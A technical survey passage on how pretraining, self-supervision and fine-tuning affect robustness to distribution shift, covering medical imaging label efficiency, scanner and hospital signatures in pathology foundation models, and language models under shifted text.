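For macular oedema, the JFT baseline reached 0.755 after fine-tuning on all 2,524 labelled photos in the Australian training set. REMEDIS scored 0.731 with none of those labels and needed 182 to match the baseline, which is 2,342 fewer. The smallest subset the researchers list is 10%, or about 252 photos, so the figure of 182 appears to be an estimate between measured points.

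The method needs more labels than the 182 used for training. Azizi and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings by training on all 2,524 photos and validating on 643 more labelled photos from Australia. A clinic could copy their settings, but it would still need some labelled photos to decide when to stop training, a step they found essential with small subsets. The 182 training photos and the full validation set add up to 825 labels.

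The measure can also make a small lead look large. In mammography, retraining on all 17,178 new labels raised the JFT baseline only from 0.711 to 0.734. REMEDIS started at 0.725, so it needed another 0.009 to match the retrained baseline. The 91% saving therefore comes largely from how little the new labels improved the baseline.

Using clinicians' performance as a fixed target avoids this problem, and the researchers estimated it at the new site for three tasks. In survival prediction, REMEDIS needed 43 labelled slides to reach the top of the clinicians' range, compared with 380 for the JFT baseline and 1,826 for the ImageNet baseline. On skin conditions, REMEDIS needed no new labels, but the JFT baseline needed only 17. The chest X-ray results are inconsistent. The paper reports that REMEDIS reached the lower end of the radiologists' range (0.843) with 4.2% of the labels, but it also reports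 a score of 0.835 with all the labels.

Azizi and colleagues estimate that the saved labels would have taken more than 5,000 clinician hours and $1 million to produce across the six tasks, based on typical salaries and reading times. The estimate is rough, partly because it counts ten minutes of a pathologist's time per slide for the survival task, although that label depends on whether the patient died of the disease, which a pathologist cannot determine from a slide.

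### What the gains come from

REMEDIS begins with ordinary supervised training on an enormous labelled collection, so the experiments test self-supervision as an addition to supervised pretraining, not as a replacement. In an ablation, SimCLR and JFT pretraining each improved on the ImageNet baseline for most tasks, and combining them worked best overall. With the larger of two network sizes, however, JFT pretraining alone was sometimes about as good as REMEDIS. The researchers did not run SimCLR alone on macular oedema or mammography because of the cost.

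REMEDIS also learned from far more medical images than the baselines, which could not use the unlabelled ones, so its gains reflect both the extra data and the contrastive objective. A supervised model could use the same images through self-training. Azizi and colleagues tried this only on skin conditions, where it matched REMEDIS with the larger network but not consistently with the smaller one.

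The exact choice of pretraining data and self-supervised method seems to matter less. For skin conditions, a first stage of pretraining on the public ImageNet-21k dataset was competitive with one on the private JFT images. Azizi and Culp report that three other self-supervised methods were also more label-efficient than the JFT baseline on the skin, macular oedema and chest X-ray tasks.

The new sites are all simulated from existing records. The chest X-rays from Maryland span 23 years, and a subset drawn from the whole period would be more varied than the first few thousand images a hospital labels after installing a model. The researchers acknowledge that real deployment has other costs, such as fitting a model into clinical work, and that measuring the benefit would take separate economic studies.

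### Small datasets without outside images

Self-supervised pretraining looks much less useful when a hospital has only its own small dataset. Espis and colleagues, in the comparison described earlier, started every network from random weights and used no outside images, and supervised training usually performed better. Their main self-supervised method was VICReg, which matches the features of altered copies of an image and penalizes features that barely vary between images and features that duplicate each other.

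The researchers also gave supervised training help that it often lacks by putting it through the same two steps as the self-supervised networks, with a frozen backbone and a new linear head in the second. The self-supervised networks varied considerably between runs, which is a concern for a hospital that trains only one model. All the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the study did not test how the models perform at new sites.

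Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues obtained more mixed results from a wider benchmark in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024), which they presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2025. They tested eight self-supervised methods on 11 medical datasets, using images of 64 by 64 pixels. They pretrained each self-supervised network on the dataset's own images, then froze it and trained a linear head. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on eight of the datasets. "Best SSL" is the highest score among the eight methods.

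| Dataset | Training images | Random start: supervised | Random start: best SSL | ImageNet start: supervised | ImageNet start: best SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 89.0 |
| Retinal photos | 1,080 | 52.1 | 52.5 | 51.6 | 54.1 |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 4,708 | 84.3 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| Skin | 7,007 | 74.7 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 79.3 |
| Abdominal CT | 34,581 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
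| Colon tissue | 89,996 | 91.5 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 83.0 |
| Kidney cells | 165,466 | 70.0 | 59.7 | 71.7 | 60.6 |

The paper reports that self-supervised learning beat supervised learning on 7 of the 11 datasets when training started from random weights. That count uses the best of eight self-supervised methods on each dataset, and four of the seven leads are smaller than half a point. MoCo v3, which had the top self-supervised score most often, beat the supervised network on only four datasets. However, the supervised networks could adjust every layer to the labels, while the self-supervised ones used the labels to train only a head. This difference probably explains the large gap on kidney cells, where labels are plentiful.

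The test that starts from ImageNet is the closest of these to REMEDIS, because it also adds contrastive training on medical images after supervised training on ordinary photos. The contrastive stage helped on breast ultrasound and pneumonia but not on skin or kidney cells. REMEDIS fine-tuned the whole network afterwards, so it could keep the benefit of pretraining while also using the labels to train the backbone.

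The two small-data studies got opposite results when comparing VICReg with supervised training on pneumonia X-rays from the same source. From a random start, VICReg scored 91.0% and supervised training 84.3% in the benchmark, while Espis and colleagues found supervised training ahead. The benchmark used about four times as many training images and tuned the settings for each method, whereas Espis and colleagues did not tune them and weighted the supervised loss towards the rarer class. Any of these differences could reverse a comparison on datasets this small.

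Pretraining on very few images also gives features that transfer poorly. Bundele and colleagues pretrained models on one dataset and trained a head on another. Across the five methods they report, the average relative loss of accuracy was 3% to 10% after pretraining on colon tissue and 13% to 43% after pretraining on the 546 breast images. Each test had a new task and a new head, so these results measure transfer rather than robustness to a new hospital. The benchmark's separate "out-of-distribution" test checks whether a model can recognise that an image comes from another dataset.

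*Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2021) provides some evidence about distribution shift at a smaller scale than REMEDIS. It found little difference between self-supervised and supervised networks on good data for pneumonia detection and organ segmentation, but the self-supervised networks did better on imperfect data and when outlining kidneys in scans from another dataset.

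The differences among these results follow the supply of unlabelled images more closely than the choice of method. REMEDIS pretrained on at least 200,000 images per task, and its largest gains came on the pathology tasks, where 50 million unlabelled patches supplemented 216 or 2,236 labelled cases. In the study by Espis and colleagues, self-supervision's one clear win also came where unlabelled images outnumbered labelled ones by 100 to 1. A hospital with 1,000 images, all labelled, has no unlabelled surplus, so it has more to gain from a backbone pretrained elsewhere. Azizi and Culp announced the public release of REMEDIS models for chest X-rays and pathology, which a hospital can fine-tune on its own computers.

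## Pathology models that still encode the hospital and scanner

A hospital with few slides of its own can now download pathology foundation models that learned from far more tissue than REMEDIS did. Virchow2, for example, trained on 1.9 billion patches from 3.1 million slides. Most developers pretrain these models without labels, using DINOv2 or a close relative, and users then usually freeze the network and train a small classifier on its features. If enough unlabelled data could remove sensitivity to distribution shift, these models should be robust to it.

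In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology models with conventional ResNets under eleven realistic changes to the images. The pathology models were consistently more robust, though mid-sized ones matched or beat the largest. Other tests show that the pathology models' features still reveal which hospital and scanner an image came from.

### How staining and scanning mark a slide

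Laboratory staff preserve a tissue sample chemically, cut it into thin sections and stain them, usually with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs each section at high magnification, and software divides the huge image into patches. Laboratories differ in how they preserve tissue, how thickly they cut it and which batch of stain they use. Scanners differ in their lenses, light sources, colour response and compression software.

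A change of scanner alone can greatly reduce a detector's performance. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) trained a conventional supervised detector to find dividing cells in breast cancer. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct, averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner.

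Training without labels can itself lead a network to encode the scanner. DINO-style training matches crops of one image, and crops from one scan share its colour tone, sharpness and compression marks, so encoding these makes the matching easier. Random colour changes during training weaken this cue but do not reproduce every effect of a scanner. Scanner effects vary a lot between images but little under these random changes, like the fog in the linear model of Van Assel and colleagues, so more slides alone may not remove them from the representation.

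A scanner signature in the features does no harm by itself, but it becomes a shortcut when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the labelled data, as in the versions of Camelyon17 that Shi and colleagues built. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive on which many pathology models are trained or tested, is an extreme case because each of its source-site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer.

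### PathoROB and its robustness index

PathoROB, a benchmark that Jonah Kömen and colleagues published in June 2026, measures how strongly hospital signatures shape a model's features. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build it, the benchmark contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes such as tumour and normal tissue. Kömen's group tested 20 models, and simple classifiers trained on the frozen features identified the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. One classifier confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue in training.

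The benchmark's main score, the robustness index, looks at each patch's k nearest neighbours in feature space, leaving out patches from the same slide. It counts two kinds of neighbour and ignores the rest:

index = (same class, other hospital) / [ (same class, other hospital) + (other class, same hospital) ],

where each count is a total over all patches. A neighbour that shares both class and hospital says nothing about which of the two brought it close, and neither does one that shares neither. An index of 1 means that biology always wins the contest, and 0 means that the hospital does.

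Suppose three tumour patches from hospital A have these neighbours, with k = 11.

| Patch | Tumour, A (ignored) | Tumour, B (biology) | Normal, A (hospital) | Normal, B (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The index is 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.5. The third patch has no effect on it.

An earlier version used a different formula, the number of same-class neighbours divided by the number of same-hospital neighbours, with k = 50. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that only one of ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. They also found that when a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 features gave a patch the wrong cancer type, the closest neighbours responsible came from the patch's own hospital more than 95% of the time,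 compared with 20% expected by chance.

### What predicts a high index

The models differ greatly. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, computed the index for 20 pathology models on PathoROB's Camelyon part, which contains tumour and normal lymph node tissue from two hospitals. The table shows nine of them and, in the last row, a DINOv2 network trained on ordinary photographs. The accuracy columns give the percentage accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier at recognising tumour and hospital. Guessing gives 50%.

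| Model | Weights | Training slides | Tumour | Hospital | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 1.13 billion | 177,000 | 98.3 | 92.7 | 0.842 |
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 3.1 million | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.806 |
| H0-mini | 86 million | 6,093 | 96.9 | 92.6 | 0.741 |
| CONCH | 86 million | 21,400 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 0.662 |
| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 500,000 | 98.2 | 96.5 | 0.659 |
| UNI2-h | 681 million | over 350,000 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.515 |
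| Prov-GigaPath | 1.1 billion | 171,000 | 97.9 | 99.0 | 0.375 |
| Phikon-v2 | 307 million | 58,000 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 0.019 |
| Hibou-L | 307 million | over 1 million | 97.1 | 100.0 | 0.013 |
| DINOv2 (photographs) | 86 million | none | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.561 |

According to BIFOLD, the best results in PathoROB came from larger models trained on more diverse data and from models that also learned from text. The table supports this only loosely. Hibou-L trained on more than a million slides but has one of the lowest scores. H0-mini is small, but it learned to copy H-optimus-0, so its 6,093 training slides understate the data behind it. CONCH learned partly from captions in medical publications, which describe the tissue but rarely the scanner.

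Across all 20 models, the best predictor of the index was how accurately a classifier could identify the hospital (rank correlation −0.95). Tumour accuracy barely separates the models, because almost every one recognises tumours well. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) reports that several studies found that features encode the hospital and scanner more prominently than biology. This is true of the models at the bottom of the table but not of those at the top.

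The DINOv2 network trained on photographs has a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it recognises tumours less accurately than any of them. A high index can therefore mean that a model encodes little about either the hospital or the disease. The index also depends on the test data. Phikon-v2 scores 0.02 on the Camelyon part, 0.62 on patches from TCGA and 0.77 on tissue from the oesophagus.

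Grisi and colleagues also found that on Camelyon most patches are in the position of the third patch in the example. Depending on the model, only 10–46% of the patches affect the index, so it summarises a different subset for each model. They proposed a margin that gives every patch a score:

margin = (d_hospital − d_biology) / (d_hospital + d_biology).

Here d_biology is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals, and d_hospital is the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. Distances of 0.2 and 0.3 give a margin of 0.2, the median for Virchow2. The two measures rank the models almost identically (correlation 0.95), but the margin also identifies the patches on which a model is weak. Even with Virchow2, 12.9% of patches were at least as close to another class from their own hospital as to their own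 class from other hospitals, compared with 99.3% with Hibou-L.

### The same slides on five scanners

Hospitals differ in their patients, staining and scanners, and PathoROB cannot separate these effects. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines. For each of 14 frozen networks, they trained classifiers on TCGA slides to predict tumour grade and three markers that guide treatment, then applied the classifiers to all five sets of scans.

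The features changed a great deal between scanners. For each slide on one scanner, the researchers found the most similar slide on another and checked whether it showed the same piece of tissue. Between the Grundium and Philips scanners, it did 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5 and 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model gave almost perfect matches with every network, so the mismatches come from differences between scanner models.

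The AUC nevertheless stayed largely the same across scanners, but the predicted probabilities changed. For most pairs of scanners, images from one led to systematically higher probabilities than images of the same slides from the other, so the probabilities cannot be well calibrated for both. Agreement between scanners on the final label, measured by a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85.

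A classifier's AUC can stay the same across scanners while its probabilities shift, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if scanner B adds 1 to every score the classifier gives on scanner A, the tumours keep the same order but their probabilities rise.

| Tumour | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Low grade | −2.0 (12%) | −1.0 (27%) |
| Low grade | −0.4 (40%) | 0.6 (65%) |
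| High grade | 0.3 (57%) | 1.3 (79%) |
| High grade | 1.5 (82%) | 2.5 (92%) |

The model scores the two high-grade tumours highest on both scanners, so the AUC is 1 on each. But with a cut-off of 50%, it misclassifies the second low-grade tumour as high-grade on scanner B. Pooling the scans would also lower the AUC to 0.94, because that tumour's score on scanner B (65%) is higher than a high-grade tumour's score on scanner A (57%).

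There is some evidence that changing the scanner shifts all feature vectors by roughly the same amount. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted H-optimus-0 features of the same tissue from seven scanners. The clouds of points had roughly the same shape but different positions. If a scanner adds a vector d to every feature vector x, a linear classifier's score becomes w·(x + d) = w·x + w·d, the old score plus a constant. Thiringer and colleagues used a classifier that also weights the patches of each slide, so for their classifier a constant shift in score is only an approximation.

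They found that neither model size, amount of training data nor release date reliably predicted robustness. UNI2-h was not consistently better than the older UNI, and Virchow2 was among the most scanner-sensitive models, despite its high PathoROB index. Both results for Virchow2 can be right because the index measures whether the hospital affects a model's features more than the difference between tumour and normal tissue does. That difference is large, so a model that separates tumour from normal tissue strongly can score well even if its features change with the scanner. The Stockholm slides are all breast tumours, which differ from one another less, so the same change in features matters more.

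The models that learned from captions, CONCH and CONCHv1.5, were the most consistent across scanners, but they were not the most accurate at predicting grade or markers. Thiringer and colleagues could not tell whether this consistency came from the captions or from the more varied images, which were taken from medical publications.

### Fine-tuning on matched scans

Subtracting each scanner's average features would remove the scanner's effect if that effect were only a shift. BIFOLD reports that corrections applied to frozen features substantially reduce hospital-driven errors but do not eliminate them. *Mind the Gap* (2022) instead pretrained a network for outlining tumours on scans of the same tissue from different machines. The network's features for matched scans became more similar, but its accuracy still differed between scanners, possibly because scanner information bypassed the pretrained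 part through the network's shortcut connections.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, left the backbone frozen and trained a small network on top of it to predict a mutation in lung cancer (in the gene EGFR). Their additional loss, ScanGen, is

(1 − α) · d_same² + α · max(0, r − d_different)².

d_same is the distance between two scans of one specimen from different machines, and d_different is the distance between two specimens on the same machine. The first term pulls matched scans together, and the second stops the network from doing this by giving every specimen the same features. With α = 0.2 and r = 1, the loss is 0.20 when d_same = 0.3 and d_different = 0.2, and 0.04 when d_same = 0.1 and d_different = 0.6.

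The mutation labels came from 1,144 public slides, and the matched scans came from 54 other specimens, scanned on six scanners. On 224 further specimens from the same collection as the matched scans, ScanGen cut the variation in predictions between scanners by 8% to 69%, depending on the backbone. Training with three scanners instead of six still reduced the variation on all six by 27%. The reduction was smallest when the training scanners were similar, such as two Leica scanner models. The measure of variation divides the spread of a specimen's scores by their average, so it can also fall when all the scores move away from zero.

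Filiot and colleagues changed the backbone so that any later task could use the result. They fine-tuned ten models, and the index, averaged over three parts of PathoROB, rose for every one, with the mean across models going from 0.72 to 0.87. The change is easiest to see in Phikon-v2. They clustered its features for tissue from the five Camelyon hospitals and compared the clusters with known labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for one no better than chance.

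| Phikon-v2 | Match with hospital | Match with metastasis |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.67 |

Before fine-tuning, the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster, and the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters, so most of the hospital signal in this dataset probably came from the scanner. The fine-tuning data included nothing from these five hospitals, so the improvement carried over to new sources.

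All four researchers work for Waiv, which has released two of the fine-tuned models, Phaet (from Phikon-v2) and Mascaret (from Midnight-12k). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that their paper leaves out the fine-tuning loss, training data and settings, so nobody else can repeat the procedure on another model.

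The study that points this out offers a documented alternative called SPECTRA. Its training data come from PLISM, a public collection in which sections of 46 human tissue types were stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, with matching positions aligned. The method needs no task labels:

1. Pick two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 positions in the tissue.
2. For each patch in the first combination, train the network to find the patch from the same position among the 900 in the second.
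3. Update only a LoRA correction, which amounts to 2.7–4.4% of the backbone's weights.

This is the SimCLR idea with a second scan instead of the altered copy. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so recognising the scanner cannot help the model find the match. The table compares the average robustness index of the five models that both groups fine-tuned.

| Model | Before | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
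|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, which makes its gains on that benchmark look somewhat better than they are. A cleaner test used 41 combinations of stain and scanner that included a stain or scanner missing from training. All seven models had to find the matching patch among 256. Their accuracy rose from 75–98% to more than 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. The test used the same tissue positions as training, so it shows robustness to new scanners and stains but not to new tissue.

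Matched scans may not be the only way to reduce dataset-specific information in a model's features. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a similar small correction with strong image alterations and found fewer signs of such information.

### Whether a better index means better diagnosis

Grisi and colleagues provide the best evidence that the index matters. They trained linear classifiers on frozen features while increasing the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data from none to perfect. Models with a higher index lost less accuracy on balanced test data, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 on three parts of PathoROB. For their own margin, the correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals included in training, but 0.64 to 0.85 at hospitals left out. The index is therefore a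 good guide to how easily a classifier will pick up a hospital shortcut, but probably a weaker guide to performance at a new hospital.

Raising a model's index by fine-tuning could work differently from choosing a model that already has a high one. Other scores also improved in both fine-tuning studies. Filiot and colleagues report that the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score over 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Most of these tests do not compare performance between hospitals, and the researchers acknowledge that the index does not directly measure robustness on a specific task.

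SPECTRA also worsened calibration for four of the seven models, even though shifting probabilities are the main problem that Thiringer and colleagues found. On one set of TCGA patches, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Because institutions and cancer types are linked in TCGA, the models may have lost accuracy because they could no longer use the institution as a shortcut, but fine-tuning may equally have removed some useful biology. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

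Biological differences may also be less likely to outweigh hospital or scanner differences when the diagnosis is harder. Grisi and colleagues tested four models that summarise whole prostate slides. The median margin was clearly positive for one model when the classes were benign and cancerous, but negative for all four when the classes were six grades of disease, though the two tests used different sets of slides.

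ScanGen comes closest to testing diagnosis on outside data. Its mutation labels came from public archives and its test specimens from a separate collection. AUC rose by 0.011 to 0.034, but with 224 specimens the standard error of one such AUC is at least 0.03, so no single gain is convincing, though AUC rose for all five backbones. The matched training scans came from the same collection as the test specimens, so a new hospital would have to supply its own matched scans.

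A model can also score poorly on feature-based tests and still diagnose well. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Virchow, whose features were among the least stable in the Stockholm study, was one of three models with encouraging robustness, particularly when the classifier's training set included a few slides with varied staining. Adding these slides uses a few labels to correct a weakness that remains after pretraining, much as retraining the last layer did for spurious correlations.

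More direct tests are becoming available. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, simulate measured staining conditions and record how a model's task performance changes. When a hospital changes scanners, it can check the model without any new diagnoses by rescanning a few hundred old slides on the new machine and comparing the predicted probabilities with the old ones.

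## Language models: pretraining and few-shot prompting on shifted text

Pathology models trained on millions of unlabelled slides still encoded which hospital a slide came from. Language models pretrain on far more varied data, since almost any text is usable, but their inputs also shift. Critics write differently from ordinary viewers, new users ask new kinds of questions, and the subjects people write about change. In experiments from 2020 onwards, pretrained language models handled such shifts much better than older networks. It has since become harder to tell which text is new to a model.

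### Predicting words

BERT learned by masked prediction, filling in hidden words, from about 16 GB of text, and RoBERTa, a later version, from about ten times as much. The GPT models learned by next-token prediction instead. For a text of T tokens (words or word fragments) w_1 to w_T, the loss is

−(1/T) · Σ_t ln p(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1)).

Suppose a model gives "beach" a probability of 0.4 after "the turtle crawled onto the". If the next token is "beach", it adds 0.92 to the sum. At a probability of 0.8, it would add 0.22.

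A developer can fine-tune either kind of model on labelled examples. Large next-token models also allow in-context learning, in which the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern. A prompt might contain two film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a third review without a label. The model's most probable next word is its classification. The weights do not change, so the examples cannot damage pretrained features the way fine-tuning damaged CLIP's.

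### Pretrained models and older networks

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen models on seven datasets. Some were transformers, the network design that BERT and GPT share. The older models were a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order; LSTMs, which read one word at a time; and convolutional networks, which scan short stretches of text.

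The table shows two of their shifts. In the first, models trained on full-length film reviews by ordinary viewers (IMDb) classified the sentiment of short reviews by critics (SST-2). In the second, models trained to rate the similarity of paired photo captions did the same for video captions. The review scores are accuracies in per cent, and the caption scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

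| Model | Viewers' reviews (ID) | Critics' reviews (OOD) | Photo captions (ID) | Video captions (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9 | 78.3 | 39.7 | 4.4 |
| LSTM | 89.9 | 63.7 | 75.7 | 38.3 |
| Convolutional | 91.0 | 83.0 | 81.8 | 62.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 89.5 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 | 94.2 | 94.3 |

The LSTM, the convolutional network and BERT Base score within 2 points of one another on viewers' reviews but up to 24 points apart on critics' reviews, so better general accuracy doesn't fully explain BERT's lead on critics' reviews. Other shifts still hurt the pretrained models. RoBERTa's score fell from 91.3 when rating news headlines to 75.5 when rating pairs of sentences from news articles. BERT also did badly when it was trained on reviews of baby clothes and tested on reviews of music.

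Pretrained models were also better at detecting unfamiliar text. When set to flag 95% of inputs from unrelated sources, a bag-of-words film-review classifier wrongly flagged 88% of ordinary reviews, while one based on BERT Base wrongly flagged 33%. Making BERT larger did not reduce the accuracy it lost under shift.

The older networks differ from BERT in design as well as in pretraining. Most of them started from pretrained word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers. One set, GloVe, was trained on about 840 billion tokens, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT, so the amount of text alone cannot explain BERT's advantage.

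### Learning from a few hundred counterexamples

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compares pretrained BERT with BERT trained from random weights to isolate the effect of pretraining. The first task is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the training set, MultiNLI, a second sentence made up of words from the first usually does follow, so word overlap is a useful cue. The test set, HANS, contains pairs that break this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists".

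The second task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The models were trained on QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora. The test set, PAWS, contains pairs that use the same words in a different order and often differ in meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | QQP (ID) | PAWS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, random start | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
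| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining helped a great deal on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues traced the gain on HANS to the training data. MultiNLI's 393,000 pairs include 727 in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second does not follow from it. When the researchers removed pairs like these, starting with those that had the most overlap, accuracy on HANS fell, eventually coming close to chance for most of the pretrained models. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. Pretraining had therefore made the models better at learning from the rare pairs in which overlap is misleading, rather than teaching them not to rely on overlap. Such learning is possible only when the shift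 is in-support.

QQP has just 247 pairs that resemble those in PAWS, and the pattern is harder to learn than the one in HANS. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on examples like those in each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to about 90% with nearly 12,000 examples.

Rare examples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes over the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. BERT Base reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work that trained it for less time. A developer who stops training when ordinary validation accuracy levels off would miss this improvement.

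### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Two studies from October 2022 compared fine-tuning with in-context learning. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. The in-distribution dataset was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The 15 shifted datasets included questions about Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, medical articles and school science textbooks. The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and used fully fine-tuned models as the reference line.

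Zero-shot and in-context models were well above that line, so they had positive effective robustness. But the best fine-tuned model did about as well as the best in-context model on the shifted datasets and more than 10 points better on SQuAD, so the in-context model's greater effective robustness did not make it the better choice.

When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-type models on 16 to 1,024 examples, each increase in the number of examples raised the SQuAD score but lowered effective robustness. Methods that change few weights, such as LoRA, were no more robust than full fine-tuning, though they were more robust in several of the image experiments. On one shifted dataset, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT were the only zero-shot and in-context models with an advantage.

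*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) found larger benefits with a stronger model, the GPT-3 version code-davinci-002. The paper compared this model, given 8 or 16 solved examples in the prompt, with RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the full training sets. MRQA tests question answering on new kinds of text. AdvGLUE contains sentences altered to mislead models, and the contrast sets contain examples that experts edited slightly to change the right answer. The MRQA figures are F1 scores and the rest are accuracies in per cent.

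| Test | RoBERTa, ID | RoBERTa, OOD | GPT-3, ID | GPT-3, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRQA | 81.6 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| AdvGLUE | 91.7 | 51.7 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| Contrast sets | 86.1 | 71.1 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| MultiNLI to HANS | 89.1 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 75.3 |
| QQP to PAWS | 89.0 | 39.5 | 83.5 | 73.7 |

The PAWS result is striking because GPT-3, with 16 labelled pairs, could do what the supervised models had not learned from hundreds of thousands. The HANS result is weaker. GPT-3 lost only 2.3 points but was less accurate than RoBERTa on both sets, although Si and colleagues write that GPT-3 did better on the OOD tests.

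On MRQA, GPT-3 scored 77.2 whether the examples in its prompt came from the familiar domains or the new ones. Si and colleagues suggest that the examples mainly serve to specify the task. In the radar experiments with frozen image networks, by contrast, labels from the new setting were essential. GPT-3 was also much larger than RoBERTa and had been pretrained on more text, so the comparison between them does not show that prompting itself made GPT-3 robust.

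However, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when part of the data was noisy.

### New users and newer text

Newer models are far more capable, but shifts in real use still affect them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists very long inputs and many-turn conversations among the shifts that remain difficult. Fine-tuned models can also be confidently wrong. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa detector of AI-written text matched or beat specialised detectors on its own benchmark, but its performance dropped on others. On ten kinds of text it had not trained on, it was at least 95% sure of its answer for 99.4% of samples.

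Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied shifts in what people ask. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on real conversations between users and OpenAI's models. Each training set came from certain months, user groups or places, and the test prompts came from others. GPT-4o then judged whether each model or a copy trained on data matching the test prompts gave the better answer.

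The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the user group changed. These are loss rates, not drops in accuracy. If 15% of comparisons were ties, for example, two equally good models would each lose about 42%. The shift in prompts may not be the only cause of the losses, because the training answers came from several OpenAI models. If the mix of those models varied between groups, the fine-tuned copies also learned from better or worse answers.

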